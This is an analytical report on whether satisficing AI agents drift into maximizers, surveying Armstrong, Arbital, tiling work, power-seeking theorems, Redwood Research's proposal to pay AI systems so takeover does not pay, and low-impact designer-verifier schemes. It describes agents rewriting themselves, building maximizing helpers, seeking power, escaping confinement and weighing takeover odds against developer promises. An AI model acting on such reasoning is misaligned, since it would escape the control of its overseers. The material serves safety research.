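# Can a satisficing agent stay a satisficer? Defenses against drift toward maximizing

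## Satisficing, self-modification and what a defense must show

Satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough, even if it isn't the best. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word to describe how people decide. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, contrasted real people with the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his alternatives, has stable preferences and can calculate which alternative ranks highest. People lack the knowledge and computing power to do this, so they set an aspiration level, consider alternatives as they turn up, and stop at the first that meets it.

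Researchers in AI safety took up the idea for a different reason. An agent that pursues a goal without limit may do great damage for a small final gain, while an agent that settles for enough seems to have no reason to. But an agent that can rewrite its own program or build other agents can turn itself into a maximizer, an agent that always takes an option with the highest expected utility. If doing so is also good enough, nothing in the satisficer's disposition rules it out. Whether any added rule can prevent this depends on exactly what the disposition is.

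### The threshold rule

Let U be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an option a, written E[U | a], is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Fix a threshold θ. A satisficer may take any option for which

E[U | a] ≥ θ.

The rule permits any option that reaches θ and requires a particular one only when no other does. If any option reaches θ, the best one does too, so the satisficer may do what a maximizer would do.

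*Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011), a short post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips it makes and whose threshold is 9. Once the agent is 90 percent sure that it has made ten paperclips, its expected utility is 9, so it can stop making paperclips and stop counting the ones it has.

This agent differs from one that maximizes a bounded utility function (one with a ceiling), though people often confuse the two. A ceiling on utility gives a maximizer a reason to remove every risk it can. Suppose its utility is the number of paperclips up to 9, with nothing added after that. If it is 90 percent confident that it has ten paperclips, its expected utility is only 8.1, so it goes on counting, or makes spares in case it has miscounted. The threshold rule tolerates enormous risk, as a commenter under Armstrong's post showed with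 a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number of paperclips is ten, so the satisficer may accept the gamble although it will almost certainly end up with nothing. The bounded maximizer values the gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and would much rather just make nine paperclips.

That second tendency is more dangerous than it sounds. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a thousand pink cars are worth no more than one. The AI still has a reason to continue after painting a car, because it can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success ranks above a plan with 0.999. If for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes one more erg of energy, the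 AI will use all the energy it can get, even though its utility is capped at 1. It may even turn all the matter within reach into pink cars, because having more of them makes it slightly more probable that at least one really is pink.

A threshold rule does better here because it allows moderate plans, although it doesn't require them. If the AI may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it may paint the car once and stop. It may also choose the plan with a success probability of 0.99999999 and everything that comes with it.

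Simon's own version differs again, because it is a search procedure. The encyclopedia article *Satisficing Behavior* gives the example of a shopper who looks at one possible purchase after another and buys the first that reaches the aspiration level, so the order of the search determines what the shopper buys. The threshold rule instead yields an unordered set of acceptable options, and a tie-breaking rule, perhaps a random draw, has to choose among them. The difference matters a good deal for an agent that can modify itself, because a search that stops early may never come across the option of becoming a maximizer, whereas the threshold rule considers that option from the start.

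Repairing the rule by requiring that expected utility never drop below θ at any later time would have a bad side effect, which came up in the discussion under Armstrong's post. Once the agent reached the threshold, it could blind itself or switch itself off. No new information would then arrive, so its expected utility could never fall.

### Consistent but not stable

The vocabulary for agents that choose their own successors comes largely from work on "tiling". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Lobian Obstacle*, modeled agents whose decision systems approve building highly similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Here, a successor is either a later version of the agent or another agent that it builds to act for it.

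A decision rule is reflectively consistent if it approves successors that use the same rule, and reflectively stable if it approves only such successors. Arbital's *Reflective stability* uses the satisficer as its example of a rule that is consistent but not stable. If a satisficer expects building another satisficer to achieve at least θ, it approves the plan, so its rule is consistent. But as Arbital's *Other-izing* points out, it also approves building a maximizer if it expects that to achieve at least θ. The threshold test depends only on the plan's expected value, so how the successor will think matters only if it changes that value. A paperclip maximizer, by contrast, ordinarily expects any successor with other aims to make fewer paperclips, so it builds only paperclip maximizers. This makes its goal stable, but doesn't show that the goal is good.

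Armstrong uses "reflectively consistent" more strictly than it is used on Arbital, to mean that a rule will always approve a copy of itself rather than that it can. In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), he wrote that satisficers are not even reflectively consistent, because in some situations a satisficer will prefer becoming a maximizer to remaining a satisficer. This report uses Arbital's weaker sense and treats Armstrong's point as a separate question about what the agent does when staying a satisficer is not good enough.

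More recent work on tiling leaves room for the same drift. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) counts a property as tiling if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. The paper sketches proofs for agents that maximize expected utility. One result is that an agent choosing its whole policy at once never strictly prefers a policy involving self-modification, provided that a policy's value depends only on outward behavior. A satisficer could easily meet this kind of standard. If staying a satisficer is good enough, its decision rule gives it no motive to change. But the rule gives it no motive to stay a satisficer either, so a defense has to supply one.

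Protecting the agent's goals does not help either. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function. A satisficer can do both and still approve becoming a maximizer, because the maximizer pursues the same utility function, U, though it is no longer willing to stop at an outcome that is good enough.

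### Armstrong's inequality

Armstrong's 2011 post tries to show more than that the change is possible. Its central claim is an inequality:

E(U(there exists an agent A maximizing U)) ≥ E(U(there exists an agent A satisficing U)).

A maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, while an otherwise equivalent satisficer sometimes chooses one with lower expected utility. Summed over all decisions, the presence of the maximizer therefore yields at least as much expected utility as the presence of the satisficer.

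Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. The exception is narrow. A commenter suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands instead of trying to take over the world, because the attempt would provoke resistance. But a maximizer that foresaw the resistance could make the same demands. The inequality holds as long as others respond to what the agent does and not to its disposition. Demski and colleagues need a similar assumption for their theorems, and call it fairness.

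If the inequality holds and a satisficing successor would reach θ, a maximizing successor would reach it too, so the threshold rule permits both. This shows that satisficing is unstable. It does not yet show that satisficers "want" to become maximizers, which is the claim in the post's title. One reader asked why the agent would not remain a satisficer if remaining one is good enough.

Armstrong's answer is that becoming a maximizer may be easier. If a satisficer's strategy for reaching its target is complicated, and it can improve itself, it may be simpler for it to become a maximizer and leave the strategy to that maximizer. This is plausible as engineering, but it adds a premise, because the threshold rule gives no weight to ease. Ease matters only if the agent searches simple plans first, breaks ties in their favor, or counts effort against a plan. Armstrong concludes that we should assume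 satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless we have very well-programmed criteria against the maneuver. The inequality supports only the weaker claim that nothing in the rule makes a satisficer safe.

Another commenter thought that Armstrong had built the problem into his definition. If an agent has a maximizer's utility function and its contentment is a separate rule laid on top, the agent will naturally treat the rule as an imposition. The commenter compared this to modeling an honest man as someone who cares only about money and lives under laws that he can suspend whenever he likes, and argued that contentment should go inside the utility function. Armstrong replied that this produces a maximizer with a bounded utility function, and they agreed that their disagreement was about words. Given the pink car example, moving contentment into the utility function is a bad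 solution. The comparison with the honest man still holds, though, because many defenses do consist of an extra rule laid on top.

### The game show

A commenter called BruceyB gave the missing example, in which staying a satisficer is not good enough. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9, appears on a game show that pays in paperclips. The host tosses a coin. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns them down. Sally knows all this before the toss.

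She also knows herself. If she wins, the 9 paperclips will meet her threshold and she will take them. Remaining a satisficer is therefore worth

(8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5,

which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would refuse the 9 and collect the 10, which makes

(8 + 10) / 2 = 9.

Of the two, only becoming a maximizer is good enough. She rewrites herself before the coin is in the air.

BruceyB called the example contrived, and it does rest on an assumption. Turning down 9 paperclips for a certain 10 is also acceptable under the threshold rule, so nothing compels Sally to take the first offer. The figure of 8.5 describes a satisficer who stops at the first acceptable thing, like Simon's shopper. Relaxing the assumption changes surprisingly little. Say she would accept the 9 with probability p. The show is then worth 9 − p/2 to her, and that falls short of 9 for any p above zero. Even a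 small chance that she will be lenient later is enough to make her present self unsatisfied. She has to be certain of refusing, and becoming a maximizer is one way to be certain. (An agent that chose its whole strategy before the toss could simply plan to refuse.)

The example also shows when an agent may become a maximizer and when it must. Let s be the expected utility of remaining a satisficer and m the expected utility of becoming a maximizer, with m at least as large as s. If θ is no higher than s, both options are acceptable and the tie-breaking rule decides. If θ is above s but not above m, remaining a satisficer is unacceptable, so an agent with only these two options must become a maximizer. For Sally, s is 8.5 and m is 9, so a threshold of 8.5 would have left her free to remain a satisficer. Any utility lost in rewriting herself would lower m and change the result again. It is hard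 to say how often θ falls between s and m in real situations. It will do so more often for an agent that expects to be lenient many times, since each lenient choice it foresees can lower s.

### When nothing is good enough

If θ is higher than both s and m, and no other option reaches it, the threshold rule permits nothing. The agent still has to do something, and its fallback rule determines what. Definitions of satisficing often leave out the fallback rule.

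*Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) gives an exact version for a related kind of agent, the meliorizer, which leaves a standing policy only for a better one. One component of the agent searches for an action paired with a proof that the action has higher expected utility than a fixed fallback policy, and another component checks the proof. The agent takes the action if the proof is valid and otherwise follows the fallback. Soares proved that this agent can approve a successor of the same design if it can prove, among other things, that the successor's proof system is sound and that the successor's fallback is at least as good as its own. This is only a consistency result, and according to Arbital, meliorizers are probably not stable either, since becoming a maximizer may well have higher expected utility than remaining a meliorizer.

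A satisficer needs a fallback rule for when no available option meets its threshold θ. One rule is to take the best option available, which makes the agent behave exactly like a maximizer for as long as the threshold is out of reach. Another is to do nothing, which is safer wherever inaction is safe but leaves the task undone. A designer who chooses the first rule and sets θ too high has unintentionally built a maximizer. Under the same rule, an agent with a sensible threshold can also start maximizing if its circumstances worsen so much that no option meets the threshold.

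### Three routes to maximizing

So far the satisficer has mostly become a maximizer by rewriting itself. Denying it access to its own code prevents that but leaves other routes, such as building another agent. A commenter under Armstrong's post observed that one should expect this from a satisficer that cannot modify itself. Another thought it the more serious problem in general, because a simple way to reach a modest target is often to build a helper that gathers resources and maximizes, and the helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has reached its target. *Mild optimization* compares this to a clever person who gets lazy and starts building an AI to do the work, because that takes only a bounded effort.

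A prohibition on "building a maximizer" has to distinguish building from ordinary activity, and where to draw that line is not obvious. Installing a thermostat already puts a small optimizing process into the world. At many points in the agent's own reasoning, too, taking the highest-ranked candidate would be as easy as taking a random high-ranked one. *Mild optimization* suggests that only a system whose every step follows fixed algorithms, known not to maximize, would avoid this difficulty.

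On the remaining route, the agent builds nothing and leaves its code unchanged, but chooses the best option each time, as a maximizer would. The threshold rule permits this whenever it permits anything. For any policy that includes self-modification, Demski and colleagues define an "effective policy" that behaves the same way from the outside but contains no self-modification. They assume that such a policy always exists, and under their fairness assumption it has the same expected utility as the original. Applied to a satisficer, this means that whenever rewriting itself would reach θ, behaving as if it had rewritten itself would also reach θ. A ban on rewriting therefore leaves maximizing behavior among the permitted options. The ban may still be useful, because real agents cannot work out every maximizing choice in advance, and a rewrite would spare them from having to.

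### Five questions for a defense

These routes, together with the difference between permission and requirement, give five questions to put to any proposed defense.

1. Does it forbid maximizing, or only make it less likely? A tie-breaking rule that usually avoids the maximizing option is better than none, but the change may be permanent, since a maximizer will seldom see any gain in changing back. With an independent 1 percent chance of conversion at each choice, the chance that the agent has converted after a hundred choices is about 63 percent.

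2. Does it hold when remaining a satisficer falls short of the threshold? Breaking ties in favor of staying the same would not have helped Sally, who had no tie to break. The answer will often depend on the fallback rule.

3. Does it cover agents the satisficer builds? This includes helpers that are not maximizers when the satisficer switches them on and might become so later.

4. Would the agent keep the defense if it could remove it? The man who can suspend the law is the warning here. If the defense is an extra rule, then deleting the rule is one more option, and the agent may find that option good enough like any other.

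5. Does it also limit the gathering of resources? An agent is non-expansive if it has no disposition to gather resources, influence or optimizing power beyond what its task needs, and a satisficer can remain a satisficer forever without being non-expansive. It might, as one of Armstrong's commenters noted, release a self-replicating paperclip factory that is nowhere near being a maximizer and is extremely dangerous all the same. *Mild optimization* makes the same complaint about agents that merely avoid trying hard: a plan that took them little effort to find could still end with the galaxies full of pink cars.

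## Defaults that favor the status quo

A satisficer can become a maximizer because the threshold rule does not determine which good-enough option the agent takes. The simplest defense is for the designer to choose in advance by giving the agent a default option, which it takes unless a stated condition requires another. This default is some version of the agent staying as it is.

### What the threshold rule leaves open

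Armstrong returned to satisficers in *Defining a limited satisficer* (2015), which first objects that the definition is too loose. The threshold rule doesn't require an agent to do the least it can to reach its goal, or to disturb the rest of the world as little as possible, though people imagine a satisficer doing both. Suppose an agent's threshold is an expected utility of 0.5, and pressing a button would make one paperclip, which is enough. The agent may press the button. It may also turn itself into a maximizer, which will press the button too. It may start maximizing something unrelated to paperclips, because pressing the button will slightly raise or lower nearly any quantity v, so either a v-maximizer or a v-minimizer will press it. Or the agent may break out of its confinement, send a helper to turn the universe into cream cheese, and then press the button.

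The rule also permits waste. Arbital gives the example of an agent with a threshold of 0.95 and a plan worth 0.98. The agent could randomize between that plan and a worthless one, and the mixture would still meet the threshold if the worthless plan had a probability of up to about 3 percent.

A designer can fill this gap in several ways. The agent can keep its current state whenever that state reaches θ. It can examine options in a fixed order, starting with those that take the least effort and have the fewest side effects, and accept the first that passes. Or it can compare all the options that pass and choose the one that takes the least effort. These similar-sounding rules behave differently once the agent can rewrite itself.

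### Keeping the current state

Let d be the default option. The agent chooses d if E[U | d] ≥ θ, and otherwise chooses some other option that reaches θ.

When the default d reaches the threshold θ, the rule requires the agent to follow d. The rule then forbids the agent from becoming a maximizer or deleting this rule, because either would depart from d. The rule is therefore reflectively stable for as long as d reaches θ, meaning that the agent approves only a future in which it still follows the same rule.

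Much depends on the choice of default, d. Leaving the world alone fails in the button case, because doing nothing produces no paperclip. An agent with any work to do would find this default inadequate and return to the full list of acceptable options, including conversion. A more useful default is for the agent to keep its present decision rule, so that it must remain a satisficer whenever s, the expected utility of remaining one, is at least θ.

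This default keeps the agent from converting itself into a maximizer but does little else. The agent can still accept the cream cheese plan, which leaves its design unchanged, and it can still build a maximizing helper unless the default covers helpers too. As Arbital points out, even an agent that seldom modifies itself may create mechanisms that do not satisfice, inside its own mind or in its environment. A check that compares the agent's main decision rule before and after a change would miss them.

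### Searching in order

A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* described a satisficer that searches like Simon's shopper. It has a function u that scores solutions, a threshold, and a sequence of proposals. Once a designer fixes all three, the agent's choice is fully specified.

The commenter called a satisficer well-behaved if it comes up with proposals in ascending order of n(x), a measure of effort and harmful side effects. Such an agent, asked to keep a room at the right brightness, would think of adjusting the curtains early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get that far.

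The search order favors staying a satisficer when the task is easy and rewriting is hard. But suppose the agent's easiest plan as a satisficer would take 1,000 units of effort, while changing one line of its program to make it a maximizer would take 5. If n counts only the work of making the change, the agent considers the rewrite first, finds that it passes, and stops searching. Armstrong's point that conversion may be easier had a gap, because the threshold rule gives no weight to ease. An ordered search does, so using it as a defense fills that gap and strengthens Armstrong's argument.

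Counting everything the successor would do helps, because a maximizer never runs out of things to do, so the rewrite would move far down the list. But n is then a forecast of the successor's effect on the world, and the designer needs something like the impact penalties in the next section. Side effects are a problem even without a successor. Another commenter objected that the ordering tacitly assumes disturbing the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone is barely harder than only making ten paperclips, the agent may do whichever its search finds first. Armstrong agreed and said this was why he wanted to penalize such effects directly.

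A strict ordering also requires a lot of computation, because the agent would have to know how much effort every plan takes before considering any of them. The first commenter therefore settled for a sequence in which effort generally rises. This makes the search practical, but a drastic plan can turn up early by accident.

### Minimizing effort

The same commenter wrote the ideal behind the ordered search as an optimization problem:

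minimize n(x) subject to u(x) ≥ θ.

An agent that always picks the option requiring the least effort among those that reach the threshold θ has become a maximizer with a different target. Suppose option x requires effort n(x), and its score V(x) is −n(x) if it reaches θ and minus infinity if it does not. The agent always picks an option with the highest V. A search that checks options in ascending order of effort and stops at the first to reach θ would do the same.

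Under the new target, the agent has no use for more paperclips than it needs. If n also counts the effort of its successors, the agent has a reason not to build one that maximizes U, because that successor would work far too hard. A tie-breaking rule provides no such reason. But the agent has no reason to limit anything n leaves out. If n counts only the agent's own effort, handing the whole task to a tireless helper is close to an ideal solution.

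The agent will also tend to do no better than the threshold, since a better result usually takes more work. If θ is 0.95 and utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent will accept a 5 percent chance of failure even if a little more effort would remove nearly all of that risk.

### Changing only for an improvement

Under a more cautious-sounding rule, the agent makes a change only if it is a strict improvement. The rule's effect depends on the kind of agent following it.

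Under a strict-improvement rule, an agent that already maximizes expected utility will normally stay as it is. It chooses the best available option by its own utility function, so a successor with the same abilities can at best tie, and the rule breaks ties in favor of staying. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues for building agents that maximize utility functions and discusses how a system that evolves can remain faithful to the intention behind its design. For such agents, a strict-improvement rule is a sensible safeguard. A successor with more computing power could still be better, and Hibbard treats evaluating such increases as a separate problem.

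For a satisficer, "improvement" could mean going from below θ to at least θ, in which case an agent that is already satisfied always keeps the current state. It could also mean any increase in expected utility, but then the agent has become a meliorizer.

With a threshold of 8.5, Sally, the game show contestant, was free to remain a satisficer, and a default favoring the status quo would have required her to. But if a rule meant to discourage change has her change whenever doing so raises expected utility, she must become a maximizer, because that is worth 9 to her and remaining a satisficer is worth only 8.5.

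Sally's case is not unusual, because Armstrong's inequality is strict whenever the satisficer has any chance of choosing less than the best option. If the rewrite itself causes no loss, the strict-improvement rule protects only satisficers that would have chosen like maximizers anyway.

### Agents with no preference about changing

A status-quo default might instead come from incomplete preferences. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. The agent has such a gap if it still has no preference after one option is slightly improved. For example, someone torn between two careers is usually still torn after one employer adds $100 to the salary.

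An agent with no preference between staying as it is and changing might stay as it is. *Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, recalls an example Wentworth had used four years earlier. An agent prefers anchovy pizza to mushroom when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom, so it keeps whichever it has. Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with this agent, but he later concluded that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves the agent worse off than another it could have followed.

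Let A+ be a slightly better version of A, and let B be something the agent cannot compare with either. Suppose the agent has A and can trade it for B, then trade B for A+. If it never trades between options it cannot compare, it keeps A and misses a guaranteed gain. If it trades freely between such options, it may start with A+, accept B, then accept A, and end up with less than it began with.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans, and it may pick any plan that is acceptable when it chooses, unless another such plan strictly dominated it earlier. An agent that gave up A+ for B will therefore refuse to trade B for A. It has no preference between A and B, but it could have kept A+, which is better than A. Petersen proves that an agent that uses this rule and reasons backward from its last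 choice avoids dominated plans, even under uncertainty.

Dynamic Strong Maximality is only partly compatible with a status-quo default. If the rule permits staying, a designer can add a tie-breaker that favors staying. But the rule forbids an agent from keeping A when it knows it can reach A+ by way of B, because the plan that ends in A+ is strictly better. If A is remaining a satisficer, B is becoming a maximizer for a while, and A+ is returning to satisficing with more resources, then the rule permits the detour through B and forbids staying at A. Applying the default to each step separately would block the detour, but the agent would then miss the kind of certain gain the rule is meant to secure.

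Repeated choices might also close the gaps, so that the agent ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling and shows that it has limits. It does not occur if the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes. If the agent discovers new outcomes, at least as many options remain open as there are "comparability classes", which are groups within which the agent can compare everything and between which it can compare nothing. However, the options that remain open are the best in their classes. The agent therefore behaves like a maximizer within each class, and the gaps between classes do not make it a satisficer, which is supposed to be content with less than the best.

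In the comments on the post, Wentworth objected that the result protects the wrong thing, because he argued that the agent picks one of several permitted plans at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that picking a plan does not reveal a preference for it, since the agent might choose differently if the same options came up again. The two were discussing the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that willingly shut down. In that setting, Petersen had a reason to care about what is permitted at the start, because the proposal needs an agent that does not mind shifting probability between earlier and later shutdown.

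Wentworth's objection is harder to answer for satisficers. If becoming a maximizer is among the permitted plans, one arbitrary choice can make the change permanent, so it is little reassurance that the agent might have chosen otherwise. Wentworth reads "no preference" as an instruction not to trade either option for the other. That reading gives a status-quo default, but it is an extra rule that does not follow from Petersen's theorems. The designer would also have to create the preference gap, because a satisficer with a utility function can already compare remaining a satisficer with becoming a maximizer.

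### Satisficers and power

A default that keeps an agent a satisficer may not stop it from seeking power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many kinds of agent, including satisficers, tend to seek power. They add to the threshold rule by having the satisficer choose uniformly at random among the options that reach θ.

An example from the video game Pac-Man illustrates the idea. The player can go one way and die at once to a ghost, or go the other way and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and with a threshold of 3, two outcomes are always acceptable. In the two cases where death has utility 0, both acceptable outcomes involve survival, so the satisficer survives. In the other four, one acceptable outcome is death and the other is a fruit,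 so survival has a probability of one half. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two cases and never less likely.

The general theorem compares a smaller set of options with a larger one that contains n copies of it, each made by swapping the labels of outcomes. Among all the ways of reassigning a given set of utilities to outcomes, at least n times as many favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. Turner and Tadepalli interpret this as a tendency to seek power, since an agent with more power can usually bring about more outcomes. They extend the result to every decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including those of maximizers, satisficers and even utility minimizers.

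The copies matter because having more options is not enough by itself. Suppose survival led to two gambles, one with a 30 percent chance of the cherry and a 70 percent chance of the apple, and the other with the chances reversed. There would still be two ways to survive and one way to die. But with a threshold of 7.5, the satisficer would die in four of the six ways of assigning utilities of 10, 8 and 0 to the cherry, the apple and death, because neither gamble reaches the threshold unless death has utility 0.

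The theorem does not cover an agent with a default, because the agent's choice depends on which option is the default as well as on expected utilities. Turner and Tadepalli describe an extreme case, a "stubborn" rule that picks the same option whatever the utilities are, and their result does not apply to it. A satisficer with a default follows such a rule only while the default is good enough. The table shows the original Pac-Man example with a default added, and with a random draw among acceptable options whenever the default is not good enough.

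| Choice rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, threshold 3 | 2 cases | 4 cases | 0 cases |
| Default is death, threshold 3 | 2 cases | 0 cases | 4 cases |
| Default is the cherry, threshold 3 | 4 cases | 2 cases | 0 cases |
| Random draw, threshold 7 | 4 cases | 0 cases | 2 cases |
| Default is death, threshold 7 | 4 cases | 0 cases | 2 cases |

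With a threshold of 3, making death the default reverses the tendency, while making the cherry the default strengthens it. A default favors whatever outcome the designer names, so it has no built-in bias against power. "Stay as you are" is therefore a risky instruction for an agent that already controls a great deal. With a threshold of 7, only one outcome is ever acceptable, so the default makes no difference and the satisficer chooses exactly as a maximizer would.

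Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading power-seeking theorems do not establish that many agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes this claim, which the argument for catastrophe needs, from two others: that power would help agents with many different goals, and that many agents are likely to pursue it. He observes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. His main target is an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues, but he expects many of his points to carry over to its extensions.

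The Pac-Man result is about what agents choose, so it goes further than the claim that power is useful. But it depends heavily on the choice rule, as the table shows, and avoiding a ghost is very different from disempowering humanity. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world. They also list cases their results do not cover, including decision-making that nobody can redirect by changing its goals.

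Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the claim that power is useful for most goals, and finds "an element of truth" in it. But he proves that, without substantive information about an agent's goals, its options cannot always be ranked by how much power they bring. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

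Tarsney assumes throughout that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he calls a substantive assumption. Such an agent ranks its possible futures in the same order wherever it starts, but the ranking and choices of an agent with a status-quo default depend on what it already has. His results therefore do not show whether a satisficer with a default would seek power.

### When the status quo is not good enough

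A default protects the agent only while the default is worth at least θ, so it doesn't help Sally at her original threshold of 9. A default can also meet the threshold at first and fall below it later. Suppose θ is 9 and the status quo is worth 9.2. If a rival then creates a 10 percent chance that the agent will lose everything, the value of the status quo falls to 8.28, and the agent may choose any option worth at least 9, including becoming a maximizer. Anyone who knows the threshold can remove the default's protection in this way.

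A commenter under *Defining a limited satisficer* raised a similar worry. A satisficer may do little while its target is safe, but it will use everything it has to stop an opponent who works against that target. Armstrong replied that he wanted to avoid this behavior and was using "satisficer" in a looser sense. His agent's threshold depends on facts such as how easy the goal is to achieve, and the agent is content to fail if it cannot succeed without upsetting the world. He wanted it to give no effective help to a maximizer of its own utility function and no effective resistance to a minimizer. An agent like this would avoid the problem, but these requirements are not a method for building one.

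People outside the agent could instead keep it satisfied. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes this for AI systems that have picked up goals their developers did not intend. Some of these goals may take little to satisfy. For instance, an AI might want a high score without caring whether the score affects the model that people use. Developers could give it a high score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. It would then have little to gain from subverting them, and it would risk losing the high score.

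To find the right payment, developers run experiments on ordinary tasks in which the AI chooses between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble gives the AI a 99 percent chance of the outcome it wants most among those that are cheap to provide, and a 1 percent chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. Developers adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two options. In deployment, they give the AI this payment on each task as long as it appears to cooperate, and may add a small bonus for good work.

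If all the AI's unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy, it should not attempt a takeover while its chance of success is below 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. With confidence of 0.8, for example, the limit is about 0.79. According to Redwood Research, this can fail if the AI also has some expensive preferences, is very confident of success, or does not believe the promise. If the AI also has ambitious preferences, satisfying the cheap ones could make matters worse by leaving the ambitious ones to determine its behavior. Identifying the cheap preferences is also hard. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having any preferences of its own. In one sample it reluctantly chose between two charity donations, and in another it refused both.

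The AI in this proposal compares payoffs and takes the larger, so it will always choose a takeover if the chance of success is high enough. A satisficer that defaults to the status quo would decline even a takeover that was certain to succeed, as long as the status quo reached θ, and the payment could keep the status quo at that level. Without the default, payment would achieve little, because a satisficer whose status quo meets θ is still permitted to become a maximizer. Trust in the developers matters in either case. If the payment is worth 1 to the satisficer, a broken promise is worth 0, and θ is 0.9, the status quo falls below θ once the satisficer's confidence that the developers will pay drops below 90 percent.

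However, paying a satisficer creates another problem. Redwood Research worries that a satiated AI might not try as hard, and suggests the bonus as an incentive. But a satisficer that has already reached θ doesn't need a bonus. If it is paid regardless of its work, the default may require nothing more of it, so developers would have to pay only for work done properly. That would be difficult in the main use Redwood Research has in mind, which is safety research that developers cannot easily check.

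## Low-impact requirements

A status-quo default protects the agent's design but not the rest of the world, so the agent could still choose the cream cheese plan. A low-impact requirement counts an option as satisfactory only if it reaches θ and leaves the world much as it would otherwise have been. This rules out creating a maximizer without having to mention maximizers, because the maximizer's later actions would change the world too much.

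### The limited satisficer

In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Armstrong lists what he would want from such an agent before proposing a way to build it. He writes S(u) for a satisficer with utility function u, and M(v) for an agent that maximizes v. Several of his conditions take the point of view of outside maximizers, whose goals may have nothing to do with u. For many goals v, M(v) should find that:

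- changing S(u) into S(v) would be of little value;
- a deal in which S(u) and M(v) trade utility functions would be of little value;
- knowing whether S(u) exists reveals little about the future;
- the existence of S(u) makes little difference to the expected value of v.

S(u) itself should also:

- not effectively aid M(u), a u-maximizer;
- not effectively resist M(−u), a u-minimizer;
- not have large effects for the sake of small gains in u.

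The condition about M(u) is the most relevant to drift, because building or becoming a u-maximizer is about the most effective aid S(u) could give. The condition about M(−u) removes a reason for S(u) to gather power in advance to defend its paperclips, but it also means S(u) will let an opponent undo its work.

Armstrong also suggests a test. Give the agent hypothetical destructive powers that cost nothing to use, and check whether it would kill everyone.

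### A designer and a verifier

Armstrong's *Creating a satisficer* (2015) tries to get these properties from two maximizers that disagree. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The designer, M(u−v), wants u to be high and v to be low. It doesn't know what u and v are, only that u has an upper bound that is easy to approach. It can affect the world in one way, by writing a design for a satisficer, S().
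2. The design goes to the verifier, M(εu+v), where ε is a small number that nobody has revealed. The verifier mainly wants v to be high. It reads the designer's whole reasoning history and makes a single decision, whether to allow S(u).
3. If the verifier approves, S() receives the actual function u and goes to work as S(u).

The verifier is hypothetical, but it decides as if someone will release it at an unspecified later date to pursue its own goal. Its decisions therefore depend on the state of the world it would find upon release.

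Suppose building S(u) changes the expected value of u by Δu and of v by Δv. The verifier approves only if εΔu + Δv ≥ 0, so v can fall by no more than εΔu. If u ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.001, the largest permitted fall is 0.001. The designer's gain is Δu − Δv, so it has a reason not to let v rise. This constraint is looser than the limit on falls, since the designer would accept some rise in v if it had no better way of increasing u.

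If the designer knew v, the procedure would protect only v. But the design must survive the veto whatever v turns out to be, so S(u) has to leave alone nearly everything that a goal might depend on. If S(u) were going to create a u-maximizer that seized the planet's resources, the verifier would veto the design for almost any v, because it would expect to face a powerful competitor once released. The designer is kept ignorant of u for a different reason, so that the design works for any utility function with an easily approached ceiling.

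Armstrong noted that a few extreme goals might dominate an average over all possible v. He suggested a soft minimum, which gives more weight to the goals that fare worst. He claimed only that the design seemed to work "for the moment".

### Taylor's lottery

In the comments, Jessica Taylor worried that S(u) might destroy what people value without changing the expected value of any v, if none of the possible goals resembled human values. Armstrong replied that destroying human values on a large scale means destroying or neutralizing humans, which is hard to do without making the task of an unknown M(v) easier or harder. Taylor then pointed out that the possible goals might contain no concepts for minds, in which case S(u) could lobotomize everyone without changing the value of any v. Armstrong answered that a lobotomized population would be much easier for M(v) to overcome, so the act has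 a large expected impact even if nobody has defined lobotomy. Taylor accepted this and said she had not understood that the verifier expects to exist later.

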